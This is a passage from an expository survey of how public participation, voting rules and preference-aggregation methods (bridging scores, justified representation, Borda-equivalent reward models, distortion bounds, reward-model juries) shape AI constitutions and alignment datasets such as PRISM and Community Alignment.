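| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers and participants | Anthropic | Anthropic | L1 |
| Claude's 2026 constitution | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | L0 |
| Danish proposal | Any citizen | Committee of developers and citizens | The committee, at later reviews | L4, if its decisions bind the developer |
| Frazier's council | Companies, researchers and petitioners | Council | Later councils; companies can forgo the contracts | L4, for federal contracts only |

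Anthropic's use of invited reviewers doesn't qualify its process for L1, because Ovadya and colleagues require some equality among participants, and people who aren't invited don't have an equal chance to take part. The Danish rating is generous, since developers would have as many votes as all the citizens combined.

Ovadya and colleagues assess a process's quality separately from its level, so a high level doesn't mean that a process is good. They ask, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed and whether the process can resist manipulation. They rate the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, for example, although Meta did not design the board to represent the public. They also warn that binding a company to a badly made decision can be risky.

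### Participation washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations involve people to make a project look fair but give them no real influence. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system through their labour or data, often unpaid and without knowing it, as when someone identifies photographs to prove they are human. In participation as consultation, organisers seek people's advice during a short project but may ignore it. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

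Their deeper argument is that companies make money by selling the same system in many places at little extra cost, while good participation has to suit each place and continue over time. A company might therefore consult a few hundred people early on and then release the product to millions whose circumstances it never considered. This applies directly to chatbots, and most of the projects described so far are consultations of this kind.

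A consultation can be genuine even if its result isn't binding. For example, Collective Constitutional AI led to a principle on accessibility that Anthropic used in a product. A consultation is a sham when a company claims the public had more influence than it did. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) add that organisers should consider who mainly benefits, since a company in need of a better reputation may gain much more than the public.

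Beltoft and colleagues admit that their design can't fully prevent a committee from ignoring everything citizens send it. Organisers could at least make this visible by stating beforehand what they will adopt and on what grounds they may refuse, then publishing a reason for each refusal. OpenAI did part of this when it explained why its staff rejected some of the changes inferred from its Model Spec study.

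### Should the public decide at all?

Some philosophers would let experts in ethics decide an AI system's values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) calls this the "epistocratic" approach, meaning rule by those who know. These experts can spot contradictions that a lay panel misses, but they disagree with one another about fundamental questions, and knowing more does not by itself entitle someone to decide for others. Ovadya and colleagues give three reasons for deciding democratically: democratic decisions can legitimise power, they treat people as moral equals, and many people together may know things that a few do not.

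The same paper warns that a procedure can be democratic in name only. It cites Schuster and Kilov, who argue that every current proposal fails to be democratic because of how it turns people's input into rules. Their argument is persuasive for projects in which company staff make the final selection, but less so for a council with binding powers.

Ovadya and colleagues agree with libertarians that people should choose their own AI for most decisions, but not for those that affect third parties or society as a whole. Choosing is also hard when a chatbot comes built into a phone or an employer's software. They object to leaving the matter to governments because regulation is slow, AI crosses borders and some governments are not democratic.

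Majorities can also be unjust to minorities. Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, says in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's document is about "vibes, not rights", and she wants guaranteed rights and outside supervision. Beltoft and colleagues protect some rights by treating provisions based on human rights as settled from the start, but somebody still has to decide which provisions those are.

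The most pessimistic objection is that democracy cannot control companies this powerful. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democratic states have never reversed the inequality that private economic power creates, and concludes that "if democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question". This is a good reason to doubt councils that depend on a company's goodwill. But the paper doesn't identify anyone better placed to hold companies to account. A government that buys a lot of AI also has leverage over them that a volunteer panel lacks.

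Control over a constitution is only part of control over AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also covers who takes part at which stage and which design decisions are open to them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop, a question that changing a chatbot's principles could not settle.

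Abiri gives an example from early 2026. Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. When the Department of Defense demanded access for all lawful purposes, Anthropic relied on its contract to refuse use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company with resisting but argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should settle such questions. Frazier's rule applies to federal contracts, so it could in principle cover military models, unless the government exempted its armed forces.

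## How selection rules and training objectives weigh disagreement

A citizens' council with binding powers would still have to turn its members' votes into one set of rules, and the same votes can produce different rules depending on how the council counts them. Developers who train a model on people's choices have the same problem, but their counting happens inside the training method, where participants can't easily see it.

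### Three scores for the same votes

Imagine that 1,000 people vote on what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide. The 700 people in group A care most about privacy, and the 300 in group B care most about safety. They vote on three statements.

- S1: The chatbot should never alert anyone else.
- S2: The chatbot should alert a contact whom the user has named in advance.
- S3: The chatbot should urge the user to call a helpline but leave the call to them.

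| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Overall support | Group-aware consensus | Max-min bridging agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 | 20% |
| S2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |
| S3 | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 0.57 | 60% |

Overall support weights each group's agreement by the group's size, so S3 gets 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 per cent. Group-aware consensus, the score used in Collective Constitutional AI, multiplies the two rates, which gives 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The table leaves out the correction that Polis makes for small numbers of votes. Max-min bridging agreement is the lower of the two rates, 60 per cent.

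S3 ranks first on overall support and group-aware consensus, but S2 ranks first on max-min bridging agreement. S1 also ranks above S2 on overall support, even though only one in five members of group B agrees with S1.

The rules differ in how much a majority may gain at a minority's expense. S3 has 175 more supporters than S2 in group A and 30 fewer in group B. Overall support would rank S3 ahead of S2 until group B's agreement with S3 fell to about 12 per cent. Under group-aware consensus, that threshold is about 52 per cent. Max-min bridging agreement ranks S3 above S2 only if more than 70 per cent of group B agree with S3.

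Selecting by overall support counts everyone equally, but it means a group with 70 per cent of the votes can win every question. Max-min bridging agreement gives the least satisfied group, however small, something close to a veto. It also ignores extra support in other groups, so a statement with 61 per cent agreement in group A and 60 per cent in group B would score the same as S3.

Group-aware consensus is a compromise between the two. Like max-min bridging agreement, it depends on how organisers draw the groups. If they split group B into halves with 80 and 40 per cent agreement on S3, the max-min score drops from 60 to 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their vote.

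### Giving a minority part of the list

All three rules score one statement at a time, so a united majority can fill the whole list. Suppose ten voters have to choose four statements. Seven of them approve only a1, a2, a3 and a4, and the other three approve only b1. The four most approved statements are a1 to a4, with seven approvals each, so the list contains no statement that the other three voters approve.

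The bridging scores don't help, because each statement has no support in one of the two groups, so the product and the minimum are zero for all five. With Polis's correction, a1 to a4 would each get a group-aware consensus of about 0.18 and b1 would get 0.09, so b1 would still not be selected.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) sets a condition on the list as a whole. If n voters fill k places, then n/k voters deserve one place. A list satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common statement includes at least one voter who approves something on the list. In the example, n/k is 10/4, or 2.5, so the three minority voters are a large enough group. They all approve b1 and nothing else, so the list must include b1.

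A simple procedure always finds a suitable list. The organisers choose the statement that the most voters approve, set aside the voters who approve it, and repeat this with the remaining voters until nobody is left or the list is full. Here they would choose a1, then b1, and could fill the last two places with a2 and a3.

Another solution is to give less weight to each additional statement on the list that a voter approves. Under Proportional Approval Voting, a voter adds 1 point for the first such statement, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. With a1, a2 and a3 already on the list, a4 would add 7 × 1/4 = 1.75 points and b1 would add 3, so b1 gets the last place.

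Justified representation protects only minorities that are large enough and agree on a statement. Two voters who approved b1 would have no claim, and neither would three voters who each approved a different statement. The requirement is also weak when the list of rules is long and the rules are popular. Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants and 95 ideas, so any 11 people who agreed on a statement would have had a claim. But the list would have satisfied that claim if just one of the 11 approved any of the 95 ideas, and hardly anyone objects to all 95.

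A proportional list also suits a report on public opinion better than it suits a constitution. A report can print a1 and b1 side by side even if they conflict, but a chatbot can't both alert a relative and keep the conversation private. As with Beltoft and colleagues' minority texts, whoever trains the model would have to settle the conflict.

### Letting a language model write the candidates

Every rule so far chooses among statements that somebody has already written, so it may miss a better compromise that nobody proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats every possible statement as a candidate and uses a language model to search among them.

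Their process asks the model to predict how well a given statement would represent a given person, based on what that person has written, and to write a new statement that would best represent a group of a given size. If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent 20. The process looks for a statement that some group of 20 would rate highly, counting only the rating of the group's least satisfied member. It assigns the statement to those 20 people, sets them aside and repeats the search among the other 80.

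If the model answered perfectly, the result would satisfy balanced justified representation, in which each statement stands for an equal share of the people. Ordinary justified representation does not require this balance. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite opinion. A list with one statement for each side satisfies the ordinary version, although a reader might think opinion was evenly split. Under the balanced version, the majority's opinion has to take up nine-tenths of the text.

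Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy. They collected the opinions of 100 US residents, had GPT-4o distil them into five statements, and matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of the new sample, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings, and only one gave a rating below the midpoint. Boehmer and colleagues describe an earlier pilot in which the process produced five statements on how far chatbots should personalise their replies.

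The model's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average on the seven-point scale, and when two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. Boehmer and colleagues therefore worked out how the guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow. They also let organisers limit the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. On data from drug reviews and a Polis consultation about improving a city, their version did better than four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality.

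Fish and colleagues wanted each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because rewarding average agreement with many partial statements would have produced a vague, inoffensive list. The vaguer principles in the Public constitution suggest that this is a real risk for constitutions.

### Testing the rules on real votes

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared the main rules on the same data. Americans had written opinions on six questions about the right to protest and voted on some of one another's. Each question had about 100 to 300 participants. The paper selected short lists of opinions by number of approvals, max-min bridging agreement, diversity, and ordinary and balanced justified representation. It also added a new rule, DiverseBJR, which aims for balanced representation while avoiding near-duplicates.

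No rule was best on every measure. On the two controversial questions, the rules based on justified representation gave the most people at least one opinion they approved of, especially on lists of two or three. On these short lists, DiverseBJR best combined representation and variety. Picking the most approved opinions represented people no better than picking at random, and sometimes worse, because the most popular opinions tended to repeat one another and please the same voters.

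Bridging was a strong compromise and, as expected, found the opinions with the broadest support across political groups. But it required participants to state their political leanings, while the other rules used only the votes.

These results are a good reason not to rely on approval counts alone, but they come from old votes on protest, and the researchers did not test whether participants would accept the lists. Software had also filled in missing votes, so the researchers repeated the comparison on complete votes from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly and got similar results. But each group there had only five people and five opinions, and the public data did not include the participants' political leanings, which are needed to test bridging.

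### One reward model for everyone

A developer who trains on comparisons of replies pools everyone's choices and fits one reward model to them. The model's input doesn't include who made each choice, so it gives each reply a single score even if people disagree about it. A minority has no list it could check to see whether its opinion is missing.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the scores a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

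For example, a chatbot could answer a distressed user in one of three ways: listen, refer the user to a helpline, or do both. Group A, with 70 per cent of the annotators, ranks them Listen, Both, Refer. Group B, with 30 per cent, ranks them Both, Refer, Listen. "Listen" wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two, so it averages 70 per cent. "Both" wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with "Listen" and all of its comparisons with "Refer", so it averages 65 per cent.

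Now the developer adds a slightly worse version of "Refer", which both groups rank just below the original.

| Reply | Average share won, three replies | Average share won, four replies |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 65% | 77% |
| Refer | 15% | 43% |
| Refer, slightly worse | – | 10% |

"Both" now has the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind. Its score rose because the comparison now includes another reply that it always beats. Whoever chooses the replies to compare can therefore unintentionally affect which one the training reinforces.

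Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in group A pretended to like "Both" least, the average for "Both" would fall to 30 per cent and "Listen" would come first again. Random dictatorship, in which the system follows one randomly chosen person's preferences, is one way to remove this incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. With groups A and B, it would give group B its favourite reply about 30 per cent of the time, but the chatbot's behaviour would vary from one draw to the next.

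Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. A minority badly needs to know about it. Training on everyone's comparisons together makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, even though mentioning it would do more good on average. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

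Pooled scores rank replies by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every reply. Developers can't assume this pattern holds for contested subjects, because a rule about religion or suicide may matter enormously to a few people and very little to everyone else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range indicates that people disagree. They tried this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring replies by the low end of a predicted range reduced this to 13 per cent, but made judgements of helpfulness slightly less accurate. This method penalises disputed replies, which is sensible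 for weapons but may be unhelpful for politics, where nearly every substantive answer is disputed.

### How much average benefit pooled training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage more precisely. They assume that each reply has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, meaning how much it is worth to them. A method's distortion is:

distortion = highest average utility the model could achieve / average utility it does achieve

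Distortion values describe the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of the achievable average.

The result depends on how reliably people pick the reply that is worth more to them. In the researchers' version of the Bradley–Terry model, someone picks reply x over reply y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is that person's utility and a higher β means more reliable choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

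(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse because they hide how much people care. Someone who picks a reply only slightly more often than its rival probably doesn't care much, but people who always pick their favourite choose the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

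The proof uses a population in which the best reply looks no better than the others in comparisons. β is set to 5, and a fifth of users value reply a at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The minority almost always picks a and the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time, so a wins about half of its comparisons overall. Yet its average utility is 0.20, about two and a half times the 0.08 of each other reply.

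Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can have at least twice as much distortion for large β, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the developer requires the trained model to stay close to the original, as developers normally do.

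The exponential result depends on an unusual case that Gölz and colleagues built, in which most comparisons involve a reply that the trained model will hardly ever write. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the other replies wrong. The researchers left open what happens when the compared replies resemble the trained model's own.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor, if the compared replies come from the same distribution as the original model's and the developer caps the rewards. If the distributions differ, the loss grows with the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper concludes that user disagreement alone does not usually make the standard method break down. These results favor having people compare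 replies that the model would plausibly write. A public consultation that trained on hand-written replies from all sides of a debate could create a harmful mismatch.

### Average reward and the worst-off group

A method with low distortion can still treat a minority badly, because distortion measures only the average. If the agreement rates for S1, S2 and S3 were each group's average reward for three replies, a developer who maximised the average would train the model towards S3, while one who maximised the worst-off group's reward would train it towards S2. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* lists a method of the second kind, MaxMin-RLHF, among the alternatives to pooled training.

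Raising the lowest reward is appealing when a mistake could kill someone, but some groups may be hard to please whatever the model does. If no reply could give one group a reward above 0.30, a developer who followed the rule strictly would accept large losses for everyone else to raise that group's reward from 0.29 to 0.30.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this by comparing each group's outcome with the best that any one fixed mix of replies could have given it. Its method also gives users different replies based on the groups they belong to. If half the users want only reply x and the other half want only reply y, any one fixed mix satisfies people half the time on average, while a chatbot with information about who wants which reply can satisfy everyone.

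People belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, so training a separate model for each combination would quickly become impractical. Brodkey and colleagues' method learns one policy for all of them from one comparison per user, with a guarantee for every group.

They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-placed group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix. That group therefore got roughly 93 per cent of what its best fixed mix would have given it, up from 78 per cent.

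Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect others. The same approach could suit a chatbot's tone or level of detail. It can't settle whether a chatbot should help with political manipulation, since the people affected may not be the users. The approach also requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to, and someone seeking help in a crisis may not want to reveal their religion or medical history to get a suitable answer.

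### Juries of reward models

With a jury, the developer keeps people's preferences separate and has them vote on each reply. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, May 2026) proposes a three-stage pipeline.

1. Learn a reward model for each participant. All of them share a few components, such as care or respect for authority, and each person has their own weights on these components.
2. When a user asks something, have the language model write several candidate replies. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
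3. As values change, recruit new people, ask them a small number of questions and fit their weights. The shared components stay the same, so this costs far less than retraining.

The jury's main advantage over a pooled reward model is its visible voting rule. Outsiders could see how each juror ranked the replies, and an organiser could change the rule without retraining anything. Freedman also expects a varied jury to be harder to exploit than a single reward model, but did not test this.

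A jury that mirrors the population does not by itself protect minorities. With seven jurors from group A and three from group B, "Listen" would win every time under any rule that selects the majority's first choice, and group B's jurors would have no influence on the result.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, because nobody has data on future values. Each person had weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Reward models fitted to their choices between replies correctly ordered 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of new replies. Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four rules: plurality (most first choices), Borda count, instant runoff, and Copeland's method, which picks the reply that wins the most head-to-head contests.

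When all the jurors came from a single century, the four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff picked the sixteenth-century jury's favourite reply, while Borda count and Copeland's method picked the twentieth-century jury's. None of the rules picked the modern jury's favourites. In a divided population, the choice of voting rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of jurors.

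These are illustrations, not evidence about real people. Freedman set the weights by hand, on the broad assumption that earlier periods valued authority and purity more and equality less. The test also had only three questions and a few possible replies to each, too few to show how often the voting rule would matter in practice.

Freedman also derived a limit on how far a jury can drift from the population it represents. If the organisers recruit new jurors at regular intervals and keep those from the last ω rounds, then:

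distance from current values ≤ fitting error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

Here δ is the most that the population's values can change between rounds. Outdated opinions add at most 2δ of error if jurors serve for five rounds, and at most 4δ if they serve for nine. But longer service also makes the jury larger, which reduces sampling error, so organisers would have to weigh the two errors against each other.

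The limit covers only changes in how much people care about the original components. If people developed a concern that those components don't capture, such as a dislike of emotional dependence on chatbots, new jurors couldn't vote on it until the developer learned a new set of components.

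## How participants, questions and discussion shape the resulting norms

The projects described so far used different voting rules, but their organisers also recruited different people and asked them different kinds of question, and only some let participants talk to one another.

| Case | Who took part | What they judged | Did they talk? | Who selected the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
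| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | One another's short rules | No | Vote scores, after moderation | A research model; one principle for Claude |
| STELA | 44 Americans from four communities | Chatbot conversations | Yes | Researchers | 38 rules, no model |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Values in three situations | Only to a chatbot | Votes and PageRank | A graph, no model |
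| Chain of Alignment | About 1,800 Americans, 7 experts | Goals (public), rules (experts) | Half the public, by text | Votes on goals, experts on rules | A scoring method, no model |
| OpenAI's study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Replies to invented requests | No | OpenAI staff | Wording in the Model Spec |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Writers of existing comments | Replies, and AI in general | No | Software | A small research model |
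| Meta and industry forums | 2,935 people in nine countries | Fixed proposals | Yes | The companies | A neutral default, according to Meta |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people in the UK | Statements on politics | Only through the AI | Members' rankings | Group statements, no rules for AI |
| AI representatives | 746 Americans | Budgets | With AI agents | An AI Policy Writer | Nothing outside the experiment |
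| Living constitution | 1,000 simulated citizens | Harmful and harmless provisions | No | A simulated committee | Nothing yet |

Three of these projects affected something a company uses, and in all three the company's staff decided what to adopt. None of the projects combined a sample of the population, discussion among its members and a model trained on the result.

### What 1,000 people can show

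Any sample can differ from its population by chance. For a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of participants who give a certain answer and n is the number of participants. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split.

| Number of people | Margin when opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
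| 50 | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 21.9 points |

If 50 per cent of a sample of 1,000 people support a rule, support in the population is probably between 47 and 53 per cent. With a sample of 50, the range is 36 to 64 per cent. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many people.

A sample of 1,000 is much less informative about small minorities. It should contain about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. If 12 of those 20 support a rule, support in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 81 per cent. To measure this group's opinion to within 3 percentage points, organisers would need either a general sample of 50,000 people or a separate sample of 1,000 group members.

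Even some of the larger projects based particular results on few participants. OpenAI's study averaged fewer than 40 people per country outside the United States, which would give a margin of error of more than 15 percentage points for a typical country. Its follow-up had about 17 participants per request, for a margin of 24 points. The study can therefore support conclusions about its participants as a whole, but hardly any about a single country or request.

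All these margins are best cases, because the formula assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of taking part. But people choose whether to join a study.

### Why quotas leave some bias

Suppose half of a population is keen on AI and half is wary of it. Eighty per cent of the keen half and 40 per cent of the wary half want chatbots to remember past conversations, so true support is 60 per cent. If keen people are four times as likely to join a study, they will make up 80 per cent of its participants. The study will then find:

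0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 per cent

Suppose the organisers now add a quota so that half the participants are women. If enthusiasm affects men and women in the same way, 80 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men will still be keen on AI. The sample will match the population on gender, but the result will still be 12 points too high. Recruiting 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error to 0.3 points without removing any of this bias.

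A quota corrects a bias only if the participants in each category have opinions similar to those of the people in that category who did not take part. This is doubtful for several projects. Anthropic's partners screened out people who had not recently read and talked about generative AI. OpenAI's participants had to read English, wherever they lived. The *Chain of Alignment* sample met its quotas but was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

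That last case suggests a partial remedy. Organisers could ask people about their attitude to AI before choosing participants, and set quotas for each answer based on a good national survey. They would still miss people who never answer surveys.

### PRISM: the same people, asked in different ways

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who gave each piece of feedback so that others could study how the choice of participants affects the result. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries. Participants first described how an AI system should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. They then had conversations, usually six each, with some of 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each reply on a slider.

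Most participants agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. Those ratings averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides.

Kirk and colleagues found that people's stated preferences were only weakly related to how they later judged the models' replies. They suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. The weak relationship still makes it risky to compare a consultation on general principles with one on particular replies, because the same person may seem to hold different values in each.

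The subject of the conversation affected the models' rankings too. Participants held two conversations on anything they liked, two on something connected to their values and two on something controversial. Zephyr-7B ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the open ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Some of this variation may be chance, since even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

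Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative British and American samples, took the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other participants.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white Americans made slightly better choices for the whole sample than mixed groups did, so they would have seemed preferable on average satisfaction alone, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

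No model suited everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite among four models. Better sampling can't solve this, because the people who will use the model really do disagree.

PRISM has its own selection bias. Its participants were born in 75 countries but are not representative of them, because they all spoke English and were mostly white, Western and educated.

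### Community Alignment: when all the options are alike

A good sample of participants can still give a misleading result if the options they compare are too similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some participants would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four replies are secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as warmth. They may well pick the same reply, which will look like agreement in the data. A reward model trained on these comparisons can't learn that some participants wanted religious comfort.

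Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed about 3,000 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four replies to each. Usually, two replies represented opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama model.

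The researchers focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first is between traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and secular-rational values. The second is between survival values, which stress economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which stress autonomy and diversity. People's choices varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. A sample with the right number of people from each country could therefore still miss most of the disagreement.

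The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the models' range covered only 41 per cent of the American participants. In Hindi, some models' replies leaned the other way. When a model wrote four English replies independently, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no traditional reply, or no survival reply.

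The 41 per cent figure probably understates the models' popularity, because the main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama reply. Americans chose that reply 61 per cent of the time, and Indians 35 per cent, though some may have chosen it more for its style than its values.

### What more varied replies changed

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". With this instruction, the average share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival reply from 30 to 53 per cent.

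To test whether this helps with training, the researchers took requests from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate replies. The first came from a single Llama model writing each reply independently, the second consisted of PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third came from the same Llama model with the new instruction. For each set, GPT-4o picked the reply closest to a target value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the trained model came closer to the target value than the untrained one, so 50 per cent means no change.

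| Target value | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, varied replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Asking one model for varied replies helped far more than using 21 models. The researchers tried four methods on two sizes of Llama, and varied replies gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations.

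This training used GPT-4o's labels of the replies rather than human choices, and GPT-4o also judged the trained models. Its labels matched the researchers' on 78 to 86 per cent of a small test set. The experiment is good evidence that similar replies hide information, but it does not show what people would have chosen.

Variety may also have a drawback. Oko and colleagues' analysis of pooled training, in the previous section, supports comparing replies that the original model would plausibly write, but a model asked to represent "diverse values" may write replies it would otherwise almost never produce. Nobody seems to have measured how much variety is too much. What counts as diverse also depends on the model. A public consultation could instead ask some participants to write the reply they would like to receive, and add those replies to the options shown to the others.

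The researchers then collected real choices for a dataset called Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so others can study disagreement directly.

The researchers wanted a sample that resembled users of generative AI in each country. But annotators had to know some English, even if they judged replies in Hindi or Italian, because the instructions were in English and reviewers needed to read the annotators' explanations. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69 per cent of the annotators were men.

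The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and used Flanigan and colleagues' selection algorithm to pick a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They could not also balance it on education. In the French subset, 48 per cent had at least begun a graduate degree and only 8 per cent had no more than secondary schooling. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

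### Do different raters produce different models?

Pooled training does not account for who gave each rating. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate models on different groups' ratings to see how much the raters matter.

Participants rated a model's replies to requests about gender, including some hostile ones, on scales such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The model had no safety training. For each comparison, the researchers used equal numbers of ratings from two groups to train versions of seven small open models. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies.

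| Groups compared | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men saw less toxicity (odds ratio 0.82) | Men's models were more toxic, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives saw more emotional awareness (1.27) | Conservatives' models showed it less often, by 4.9 points |
| Black and white participants | Black participants saw more emotional awareness (1.44) | Black participants' models showed it less often, by 4.6 points |

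The differences in ratings are smaller than they may sound. Men rated replies "18% less toxic", according to the paper's summary, but this figure refers to odds. If 40 per cent of women agreed that a reply was toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean that about 35 per cent of men did. People within each group also disagreed a lot, and the researchers found no significant difference in toxicity ratings between Black and white participants or between conservatives and liberals.

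The last two rows show why ratings can't be used to measure how a model will behave. Conservative and Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because generous ratings separate the best replies from the rest less clearly, so a model learns less from them.

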